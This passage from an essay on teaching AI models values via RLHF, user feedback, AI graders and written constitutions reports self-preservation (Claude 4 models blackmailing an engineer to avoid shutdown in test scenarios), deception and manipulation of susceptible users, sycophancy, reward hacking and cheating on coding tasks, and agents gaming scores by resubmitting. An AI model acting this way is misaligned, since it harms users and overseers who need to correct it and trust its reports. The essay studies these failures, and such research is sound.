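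The most reliable version reset the policy to the starting model at the beginning of every round. When the policy instead continued from its previous state, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization. The fourth-round policy in the recommended procedure is therefore a fresh copy of the starting model, trained with a reward model whose training data includes the mistakes of earlier policies. Only the comparisons accumulate across rounds, so the procedure hardly amounts to a lasting relationship between teacher and pupil.

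### How much fresh answers help

The largest reported gain comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model using simulated raters based on a much larger model. Their offline method collected 200,000 choices between answers from the starting model before training the policy. Their best online method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, and did as well with fewer than 20,000. Extrapolating from their results, they expect a million online choices to match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold gain.

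The tenfold gain doesn't measure freshness alone. The method also estimated where the reward model was uncertain and used this to select which answers to compare. That resembles a pupil asking about the cases she isn't sure of more than a teacher noticing what she has got wrong. Another change prevented a sudden loss of performance that had affected earlier online methods. If p is the predicted probability that an answer beats its rival, the push towards that answer is

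p − 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small positive number. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the better answer gets +0.35 and the worse one −0.25, so encouragement slightly outweighs discouragement. The same simulated raters supplied the training choices and judged the final models, so the result depends on how closely they resemble people.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect gains from collecting feedback on the current model's answers. It shows that if each batch is large enough, the policy's answers after an update better represent those of the ideal policy, so the next update makes a smaller error. A learner restricted to answers from the starting model lacks this advantage. The number of comparisons it needs grows at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε here is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes at least four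 times as many comparisons.

But a model's own answers are useful only if some of them are worth encouraging. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared a fixed collection of answers with answers each model had just written. In both cases, a preference model rather than people chose the better answer. The table shows the percentage of times each model then beat reference answers on a standard test, adjusted for length.

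| Training | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round on fixed answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round on its own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Two rounds on fixed answers | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed answers, then its own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 gained most from its own answers from the first round. Zephyr needed a round of other models' answers first, and Phi-2, the smallest, got worse with its own answers in the first round. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model needs varied examples early on and high-quality ones later. The pupil who mostly flattered and never told the truth kindly also needed examples from outside.

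*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that a model's own answers helped most in maths and coding, where an answer is right or wrong, while other models' answers helped more in creative writing and personal recommendations. Moral advice is probably closer to recommendations than to coding in how much people disagree about it. If so, a model's own fresh answers may help less in teaching values than these benchmark gains suggest. None of these experiments tested whether a model kept to a value when it wasn't being watched.

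### Gains without any new judgments

Repeated rounds provide some of their benefit even when raters give no new feedback. This is puzzling, because sampling more answers from a model can't create information about what people prefer. If the reward model's only information about preferences comes from the original comparisons, its scores for new answers add nothing to that information.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that under idealized conditions, training through a reward model should give the same result as training directly on human comparisons. They then tested this on summarization. One group of models learned directly from the comparisons by direct preference optimization (DPO). For the other group, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 new summaries of each text, and the models learned from the best and worst. The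 second group performed clearly better, with no extra human data.

The researchers considered several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of texts made almost no difference, so more practice alone wasn't enough. They found the most support for the idea that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple standard from the comparisons, and the policy then only has to search for answers that meet it. In their tests, a much smaller reward model picked out good summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy.

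Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, asked whether a model could get this benefit without writing new answers at all. They trained a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons and used its probabilities to soften the original verdicts. In DPO, the choice of A over B counts as certain, even if the rater nearly chose B. In their method, the training target for A is

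α + (1 − α)p

where p is the reward model's probability that A is better and α sets how much weight the original verdict keeps. With α = 0.2 and p = 0.6, the target is 0.68 instead of 1, so the policy learns that the choice was close.

They compared this with three rounds of iterative DPO, in which the policy wrote new answers and the same kind of reward model labelled them. A larger gold reward model supplied the original verdicts. The table shows the average win rate against two sets of answers. For the last two columns, they reversed some of the original verdicts.

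| Method | No verdicts reversed | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed comparisons | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Softened verdicts | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

When the verdicts were clean, softening them closed half of the gap between ordinary and iterative DPO. Training took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call softening and iterative DPO comparable, although iterative DPO still scored almost five points higher.

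Neither the half that softening recovered nor the other half can come from a teacher adjusting to the pupil. With softening, the policy wrote nothing new for a teacher to adjust to. For the other half, the policy practised on its own answers, but it checked them against a reward model trained only on the original verdicts. A pupil may likewise improve a good deal by working through extra exercises with last term's answer key, without anyone teaching her.

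The last column shows the danger of practising alone. When 45% of the verdicts were wrong, the reward model learned little of use, and every further round made the policy worse. A teacher looking at the third round's answers would presumably have noticed the problem, but the procedure had no step at which anyone looked at them.

### What another round restores

When raters judge each new version of the assistant, they give feedback on its current mistakes, which fixed data can't provide. If the assistant has started to write about circumstances beyond its control, raters can reject those sentences. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues suggests that this feedback is useful.

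Repeated rounds of feedback don't provide a rater who remembers the earlier rounds. A different contractor may judge each round, and even one who has worked on all four rounds can only choose between two answers, so her feedback can't depend on the policy's history the way a dog trainer's feedback depends on the dog's. The model also doesn't learn who she is or whether she has changed her mind between rounds.

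Iteration worked in these experiments without a lasting relationship between rater and model. The simulations show this most clearly, because their raters were fixed functions that compared two answers and retained nothing. This counts against the idea that feedback needs a lasting relationship to stay up to date, but it leaves open whether a rater who remembered would do better.

### Users who come back

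Someone who has used the same assistant every morning for a year has a history with it that no contractor has. He knows its usual faults and can explain in words what was wrong with an answer. He also lives with the results: if the assistant helps him invent a fever to miss work, his boss may find out. But the developer may replace the model during that year and keep the name, so he may end up teaching a different model.

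An ordinary reward model scores one reply at a time, which favours answering immediately over asking what the user means. In *CollabLLM*, Shirley Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model by scoring each reply on simulations of how the conversation would continue. When 201 people tried the resulting model, their satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the comparison model and they spent 10.4% less time. The model learned to look further ahead, but each simulated user it learned from existed for only one conversation.

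In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Eric Han and colleagues at Meta instead trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a "love" reaction, and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test. Han and colleagues warn that optimizing for them leads to reward hacking unless the developer balances it carefully against the other goals.

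A user's next message gives more information than a reaction does. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues (2025) used real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection. When a user's follow-up showed that an answer was unsatisfactory, a model rewrote the answer to fit the follow-up, and the researchers treated the new version as preferred to the original. In a second method, they summarized each user's earlier conversations as a "persona" and gave it to the reward model, so that the score depended on who was asking. Both methods improved personalization and instruction-following.

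This comes closer to the father and daughter than any rating project does, because the correction is in words and comes from the person with the problem. But the persona describes the user, who is the teacher here, and doesn't record how the model's own conduct has changed. Users' messages also vary in how useful they are for training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi (2025) found that training on the content of such messages improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. The results also depended heavily on the quality of the user's original prompt.

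A chatbot with a memory feature stores notes about a user and reads them in later conversations, usually without any change to its parameters. The notes let the chatbot recognise the user, as a pupil would recognise a teacher. But they are mostly about the user's job, tastes and opinions, so the pupil is modelling the teacher, which is the reverse of pupil modelling.

### When the learner models the teacher

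OpenAI has described what can happen when users' approval enters training. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. By OpenAI's account, the updated model tried to please people not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier post, it said it had focused too much on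 short-term feedback.

The update had done well in automated tests, and the few users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. These testers spend time with each new model before its release, so they were the closest thing in the process to teachers who knew the pupil. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the favourable numbers.

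Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from the episode how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this kind of feedback on its own in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on the approval of simulated users, some of whom could be won over by manipulation, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, when a booking system failed, a model might tell the user that the booking had gone through.

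In the most worrying experiments, only 2% of the users were susceptible. The models learned to identify these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

The rarity of susceptible users offers little protection, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, and that endorsing a reckless plan raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 30 percentage points with them and lowers it by 10 with anyone else. A model that endorsed everyone's reckless plans would lose 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 9.2 points on average. A model that endorsed only the susceptible users' plans would gain 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. That average gain is tiny, but in each conversation with a susceptible user the incentive to endorse the plan is the full 30 points, and feedback from the other 98% of users does nothing to counteract it.

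Williams and colleagues tried further safety training and used other models to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who checked only average behaviour could easily miss how the model treated one user in fifty.

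This reverses part of the case against anonymity. A model that can't tell its raters apart can exploit only the weaknesses that many of them share. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) shows that such weaknesses exist. Ordinary RLHF made a model better at convincing people without making it more often right. Evaluators working under time limits became 24.1% more likely to accept wrong answers about a text, and 18.3% more likely to accept faulty programs. But a model that knows its teacher can also fit the deception to that person.

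Later research with real people suggests that they would reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on their approval would therefore have reinforced answers that made their conflicts harder to resolve.

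Shomik Jain and colleagues studied memory directly in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. They report that stored user profiles produced the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models moved towards a user's outlook only when they could infer it accurately from the conversations. But some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the user, so modelling the teacher can't fully explain the increase.

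### The same fault between people

Defenders of learning from users can reply that people do this to each other all the time. The six-year-old blamed her brother for the lamp because she had a good model of her father and knew he would shout. Pupils work out what a teacher likes to read, and employees laugh at the boss's jokes. Modelling a teacher isn't wrong in itself, since assistance games depend on it. It becomes a problem when the learner aims at the teacher's approval instead of whatever the approval was meant to encourage.

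Approval misleads in human institutions as well. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Scott Carrell and James West (2010) studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Students gave better ratings to professors who raised their marks in the current course, but those professors' students did worse, on average, in later, more advanced courses. A university that promoted staff purely on student ratings would slowly make the same mistake that OpenAI described.

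The reply is right that the fault isn't unique to machines, but the academy could discover it because its students went on to other courses with other teachers. Families have a similar check. The father found the toothbrush dry, and because he remembered what his daughter had told him, he could change how he responded. But a user who gives a reckless plan a thumbs-up usually does so before the plan fails, and the thumbs-up stays in the data afterwards.

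Developers could copy this check without the relationship. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to help customers choose products. When customers rated the advice immediately, as in ordinary RLHF, the chatbots learned to mislead them. The researchers then showed raters a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the customer needed, before asking for a rating. Chatbots trained this way were more useful to people and left them more satisfied.

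Other people provide a further check. Roos Vonk (2002), in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, found that people who were flattered liked the flatterer more than onlookers did. When a child charms her father, her grandmother may still notice what she is doing. Most conversations with a chatbot have no onlooker, and a memory feature gives the chatbot more of the user's history than it gives anyone who might warn him.

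A parent can also want something other than to be pleased. If the father notices that his daughter now confesses mainly to be thanked, he can thank her less. Users can hold back approval too, but many come for help or company and have no reason to think of themselves as teachers. A child who learns to get her way with her father has learned this about only one person, whereas a model trained on pooled approval applies what it has learned to everyone who shows the same signs.

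Affection isn't a reliable check and can weaken the other checks. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when users said they were sad. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested at losing the older model that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

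## AI raters and written principles as teachers

Human raters get tired, judge inconsistently and can be swayed by flattery. A language model can judge every answer by the same written principles without tiring, and can write out its reasons. Developers now use such models to grade answers, write training material and, most recently, design the training itself. How much this resembles teaching depends on what information the judging model has about its pupil and whether it shares the pupil's faults.

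### How a model comes to grade itself

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their constitution was a short list of principles stating the values a model should have, and they used it in two stages.

They began with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to draw out bad answers. They had the model criticise each answer under one principle, chosen at random, and then rewrite it. They repeated this with other principles. For the user who wants a note about a fever, the first answer might be a convincing note, the criticism might be that it deceives the boss, and the rewrite might be a request for a day's leave. The researchers then trained the original model on the rewrites but left out the criticisms, which gave the reasons for the changes.

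In the second stage, the retrained model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model received both, together with a principle, and had to choose. The reward model's training target was

target for A = p_A/(p_A + p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the feedback model gave to replying "A" and "B". Models supplied about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supplied about 135,000 for helpfulness. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it usually ended up almost certain, so the researchers kept the target between 0.4 and 0.6. A target of 0.6 puts the two scores only 0.41 apart, as the 60–40 split over the reply to the grieving user did, so an AI verdict of this kind conveys as little as a contractor's click about how much better one answer is.

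One practical reason Anthropic gave for using principles is that people can read a constitution and the developer can adjust it, whereas large-scale human feedback sets a model's values implicitly. This is an advantage, but the principles affect the model being trained only through the feedback model's interpretation of them, which depends on the human text and human ratings that the feedback model learned from.

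### A constitution addressed to the model

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a document of more than 10,000 words, saying it had come to believe that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. According to Fortune (2026), models still use the principles to criticise and revise their own answers during training. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* adds that the company uses the document to create synthetic training data, which is text written by models.

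Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for Claude, and much of it consists of reasons. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions but generally prefers judgment to rules, partly because a narrow rule can teach something unintended. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone mentions emotions, even when this doesn't help the person, might generalise and come to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The six-year-old made a similar mistake when she took "don't lie" to mean "say everything you think".

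Anthropic asks Claude to trust it above all on oversight. For now, it wants Claude not to undermine correction, retraining or shutdown, even when Claude is confident that Anthropic is wrong. The reason is that nobody can yet verify whether a model's values are good. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it may not lie or sabotage. In return, Anthropic promises to explain its reasoning, develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement, ask for its feedback on major decisions that might affect it, and give it more autonomy as trust increases.

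Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to hold the values as its own, because it expects imposed values to be brittle. Yet it doesn't want Claude's acceptance of oversight to depend on whether Claude finds the reasons convincing, a tension it acknowledges. An authority might want such an exception because, as Kelman and Hamilton described, people who have internalized a society's standards judge each order for themselves.

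A document addressed to the model also lacks the back-and-forth of a conversation. When the father explains to his daughter why blaming her brother was unfair, he can tell from her reply whether she has understood, and try again if she hasn't. Anthropic collects comments on the constitution from current Claude models, and several contributed to writing it. But a model has mostly finished its training by the time it comments, and a later model learns from the revised text.

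### Teaching the reasons

In fictional scenarios that Anthropic used to test its Claude 4 models, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened mainly because safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned from human text, where stories about AI often end badly. The researchers also considered whether Anthropic had rewarded such behaviour by accident, or whether it was a side effect of training in other skills.

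Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used RLHF on ordinary chats. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its usual alignment training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Preference training had therefore failed to generalise well to new situations. But this doesn't show that the raters' anonymity was to blame, because misbehaviour fell faster when Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests the same and added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions.

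Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This resembles what Kelman called identification, in which a person's new behaviour depends on having a particular role in mind.

They then compared ways of teaching the model to behave better. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

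| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI acts well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in its answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these examples with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most impressive result because those training examples were much less like the test. The AI in them only gave advice and had nothing at stake, yet the model trained on them behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself. It also did better in a broader automated check for misbehaviour than models trained on dilemmas similar to the test.

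Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because the better examples differed in more than their reasoning. To produce the advice, a model drafted an answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. Rewriting may have improved the explanation, the advice or the tone, and the experiment doesn't show which of these made the difference.

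The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. Still, the models answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently, so they hadn't fully taken on the character.

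### Describing a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah suggest why such documents could work. They argue that a language model learns from human text to imitate many characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, an example of the assistant refusing to blackmail someone is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, and can influence how it behaves in unrelated situations.

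Developers call it character training when they train a model to show consistent traits that they have described in writing. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used it to teach an attitude to risk. An AI with bad goals might accept a modest, certain payment for cooperating with people if it disliked gambling on a rebellion. The researchers wanted a definite degree of caution, which they expressed as

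u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

where x is an amount in dollars and u(x) is how much the agent values it. An agent with these values treats a 50% chance of $100 as equivalent to a certain $38, so it would prefer $40 in hand. But it values a 75% chance of $600 at about $138 and would turn down a certain $5 to take that gamble.

The teacher was a copy of the pupil with the constitution in its prompt. The pupil wrote answers without seeing the constitution, and training reduced the average of

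log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|c,x))

where π(y|x) is the pupil's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|c,x) is the copy's probability of giving it when the prompt also contains the constitution, c. This is nearly the same as the penalty for drifting in RLHF, but it pulls the pupil towards the way the earlier model would have answered with the constitution in front of it. No person rates anything. The feedback is on-policy, and it covers every word of an answer, so the pupil gets far more information than from one verdict on the whole.

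Dhoot and colleagues tried 12 constitutions on four models. The two Gemma models came close to matching their teachers, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. But when the questions took a different form, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked answers to the standard questions. On Gemma, those simpler methods did as well or better.

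Statements about what the agent is like, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than instructions for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. As a side effect, the training made all four models prefer immediate rewards more than before. A character description can therefore carry over to new situations with both wanted and unwanted effects.

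### When later rewards favour the opposite

None of those experiments rewarded a model for breaking the rules after it had learned them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) did, using a method that builds on one introduced in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Chloe Li and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues train a model on documents about the developer's rules after it has learned from general text but before it learns to act as an assistant. They compared bare rules with the same rules plus the values behind them. As Khursheed and colleagues describe the results, the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it.

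Khursheed and colleagues trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, each on one of three constitutions. All three contained the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The rules about America and cheese were useful markers because the model had neither preference beforehand. The first constitution gave no reasons for the rules. The second presented them as binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four from the rule about America. Each copy learned its constitution from documents, then from sample answers, and finally from an AI judge's scores.

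In later runs, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests. On new requests of the same kind, the original model's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and they roughly matched the original after 120 steps. When the researchers also kept rewarding them for following the constitution on other prompts, the rate rose only to 65%. Character training thus slowed the change but didn't prevent it. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm changed about as slowly, so learning such a rule doesn't explain the delay.

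In the other runs, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat there too, even when a quarter of the training still rewarded following the constitution.

The character survived better in behaviour that the training didn't reward. After the programming runs, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks. After the runs that rewarded harmful answers, lying increased in the original model but barely changed in the character-trained ones. The cheese preference mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even when later training didn't reward breaking any rule.

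The character-trained models gave harmful answers even though they had retained their rules. Before 92% of these answers, their written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a crime was not violent. The same was true of 34% of the original model's harmful answers. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution didn't restore refusals to their earlier level.

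### Whether these results conflict

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it agreed with the documents. They say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where the training encourages cheating. They tested whether values carried over to new situations, while Khursheed and colleagues tested whether values withstood rewards for the opposite. A model could pass the first test of internalization and fail the second, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

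The findings about reasons are harder to reconcile. Behaviour differed little between the three constitutions, either before or after the opposing rewards. But each constitution had only one run of character training, on one fairly small model, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

The reasons may also have been poor. In the third constitution, the reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. The model had only just learned to care about America, and this was the preference that later faded. Kelman thought people internalize a value when it fits values they already have. A model trained on human writing has read far more about the suffering that harm causes than about how harm affects the market for American software. Comparing those two reasons would be a fairer test of whether explanation helps.

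Other findings on durability are mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite Sid Baines and colleagues (2026), who erased the effects of such documents with a small amount of conflicting data. They also cite Akshay Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026), whose models, trained by reinforcement learning towards beneficial traits, resisted harmful retraining better than comparable models. Opposing rewards are a harsh test, however, because half of the training material in the runs that favoured harmful answers rewarded the forbidden behaviour. Most children would face less pressure than that from one bad influence at school.

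### Automated researchers and their pupils

An AI grader normally gets one answer or one pair of answers at a time. An automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that designs training for another model, is closer to a teacher who studies a pupil. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them ten alignment failures to mitigate, one at a time.

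| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Says what it has privately shown it knows to be false |
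| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The researchers chose these failures and told the agents how badly the pupil did on each test, so the agents had to find a remedy but didn't have to diagnose the problem. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received the model's new scores. It then started again with notes on what it had already tried, and could read the other agents' results.

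For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

If training raised a score from 0.6 to 0.9, it closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the tests, so a method that did very well on two tests but made no progress on a third scored zero.

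The agents couldn't train the pupil to copy them or any stronger model. Most of their methods used the pupil's own answers, sorted or edited, as a tutor might show a student her own better attempts. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The gains also appeared on tests that the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

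For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents also had an advantage because they could revise a method after seeing its score, while the people submitted one idea and never saw how it did. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores exaggerates the agents' success.

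The difference between revising and submitting once is relevant to teaching, though. A tutor who sees the result of one lesson before planning the next has an advantage over an expert who writes a lesson for a pupil she will never meet. Comparing the agents with people can't show how large this advantage is, because the two groups differed in many other ways. The researchers could measure it by letting people revise their methods or by preventing the agents from doing so.

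The researchers also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution used roughly 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But the early version already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to improve its data. Neither this trial nor the main experiment tested whether the gains would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

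### Which ingredients AI feedback supplies

The two kinds of AI teacher supply different relational ingredients.

| Ingredient | AI grader with written principles | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A steady standard, but no memory of the pupil | Notes on earlier attempts, but a pupil that starts afresh |
| Pupil modelling | None beyond the answers it is judging | Scores on several tests |
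| Adjustment | Different feedback for different answers | New methods based on earlier results |
| Trust | No way for the pupil to check the grader's record | None, since the pupil doesn't know who designed its training |
| Warmth | Only what the training text describes | None |

In ordinary RLHF, the model keeps what it has learned while raters come and go. Automated researchers reverse this, because each method starts from the same untrained copy of the model. The researcher accumulates notes, but the model never builds on earlier lessons. Similarly, a parent who could replay the evening of the broken lamp 150 times and keep the best version would learn a great deal, but his daughter would have been taught for only one evening.

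The shared notes may help. In a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, good records can provide some of what continuity does, as when a new schoolteacher reads a pupil's file.

In this research, humans did the best job of modelling the pupil. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that Claude blackmailed people in some stories, considered several explanations and tested them by changing Claude's name and training. The father did something similar when he worked out why his daughter lied. The automated researchers had scores and a description of the fault, which is more than a contractor has, but nobody asked them to explain the pupil's behaviour.

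Kutasov and colleagues trained a model partly on stories about AI characters who set healthy boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these stories made misbehaviour 1.3 to 3 times less frequent. The researchers don't know whether the emotional content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked. Either way, the model learned from descriptions of warmth, not from anyone's affection for it.

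### A teacher with the pupil's own faults

An AI grader may share the mistakes of the model it trains, because the two may be the same model or have had similar training. Suppose a model misjudges 100 of 1,000 moral cases, and two graders each misjudge 100 as well. A grader whose mistakes are independent of the model's would catch about 90 of the model's mistakes and agree with it on about 82% of all cases. A near-copy that repeats 80 of the mistakes would catch only 20 and agree on 96%, so a developer who chose the grader that agreed more with the model would get the one that catches fewer mistakes.

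Kutasov and colleagues may have run into this problem. When they selected training examples using the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF, the results were even worse than with a language model they had told exactly what to look for. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of good behaviour in these dilemmas.

Yet the same research shows that a model can improve its own teaching material. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice, and rewriting it with the constitution in view made the difference between 19% and 1%. The teacher in the risk-aversion study was also a copy of the pupil with extra text in its prompt. In both cases the model could already produce better answers when given the principles, and training made it do so without them. This method can't correct a model's misunderstanding of a principle, because the teacher and the pupil share it.

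Developers can reduce the risk by using different models for different jobs. Khursheed and colleagues relied on Claude models for most of their judging, but they got similar results when they repeated their main comparisons with other judges. The risk was greater for Chen and colleagues, who used Opus 4.8 for both the agents and the monitor that confirmed cases of cheating.

### Consistency without a track record

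A developer can apply the same constitution throughout training, but that consistency doesn't show that the developer has earned trust. A model in training can't check its developer against what it already knows, as the five-year-olds in Corriveau and Harris's experiment could check a teacher. It learns of the developer's promises from text the developer chose, and if training leads it to treat those promises as true, it will do so whether or not the developer keeps them.

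In the constitution, Anthropic says that people's trust in anyone's judgment usually depends on insight into that person's intentions and abilities, gained through direct checks, a track record or both. Anthropic applies this to how far people should trust AI. It offers a model much less help in judging how far to trust Anthropic, although it acknowledges that it has more information and power than Claude. It also says it is still working out how to balance honesty towards Claude against the need to test Claude in artificial scenarios.

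Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the learned parameters) of models it has released and to interviewing models before it retires them. Outsiders can report whether it keeps these promises, and later models will probably learn from those reports. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model can absorb more from a source that the rest of its data has confirmed. A good record of keeping promises might therefore affect several generations of models, but nobody seems to have tested this with a developer's promises.

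The document can also change. The blogger thezvi writes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the United States Constitution is powerful partly because it is hard to amend, but thinks it is far too early for Anthropic to make its own document as hard to change. Parents change their rules too, and a child who remembers the old ones can ask about the change. A new model may have read the earlier constitution, but it has never operated under it.

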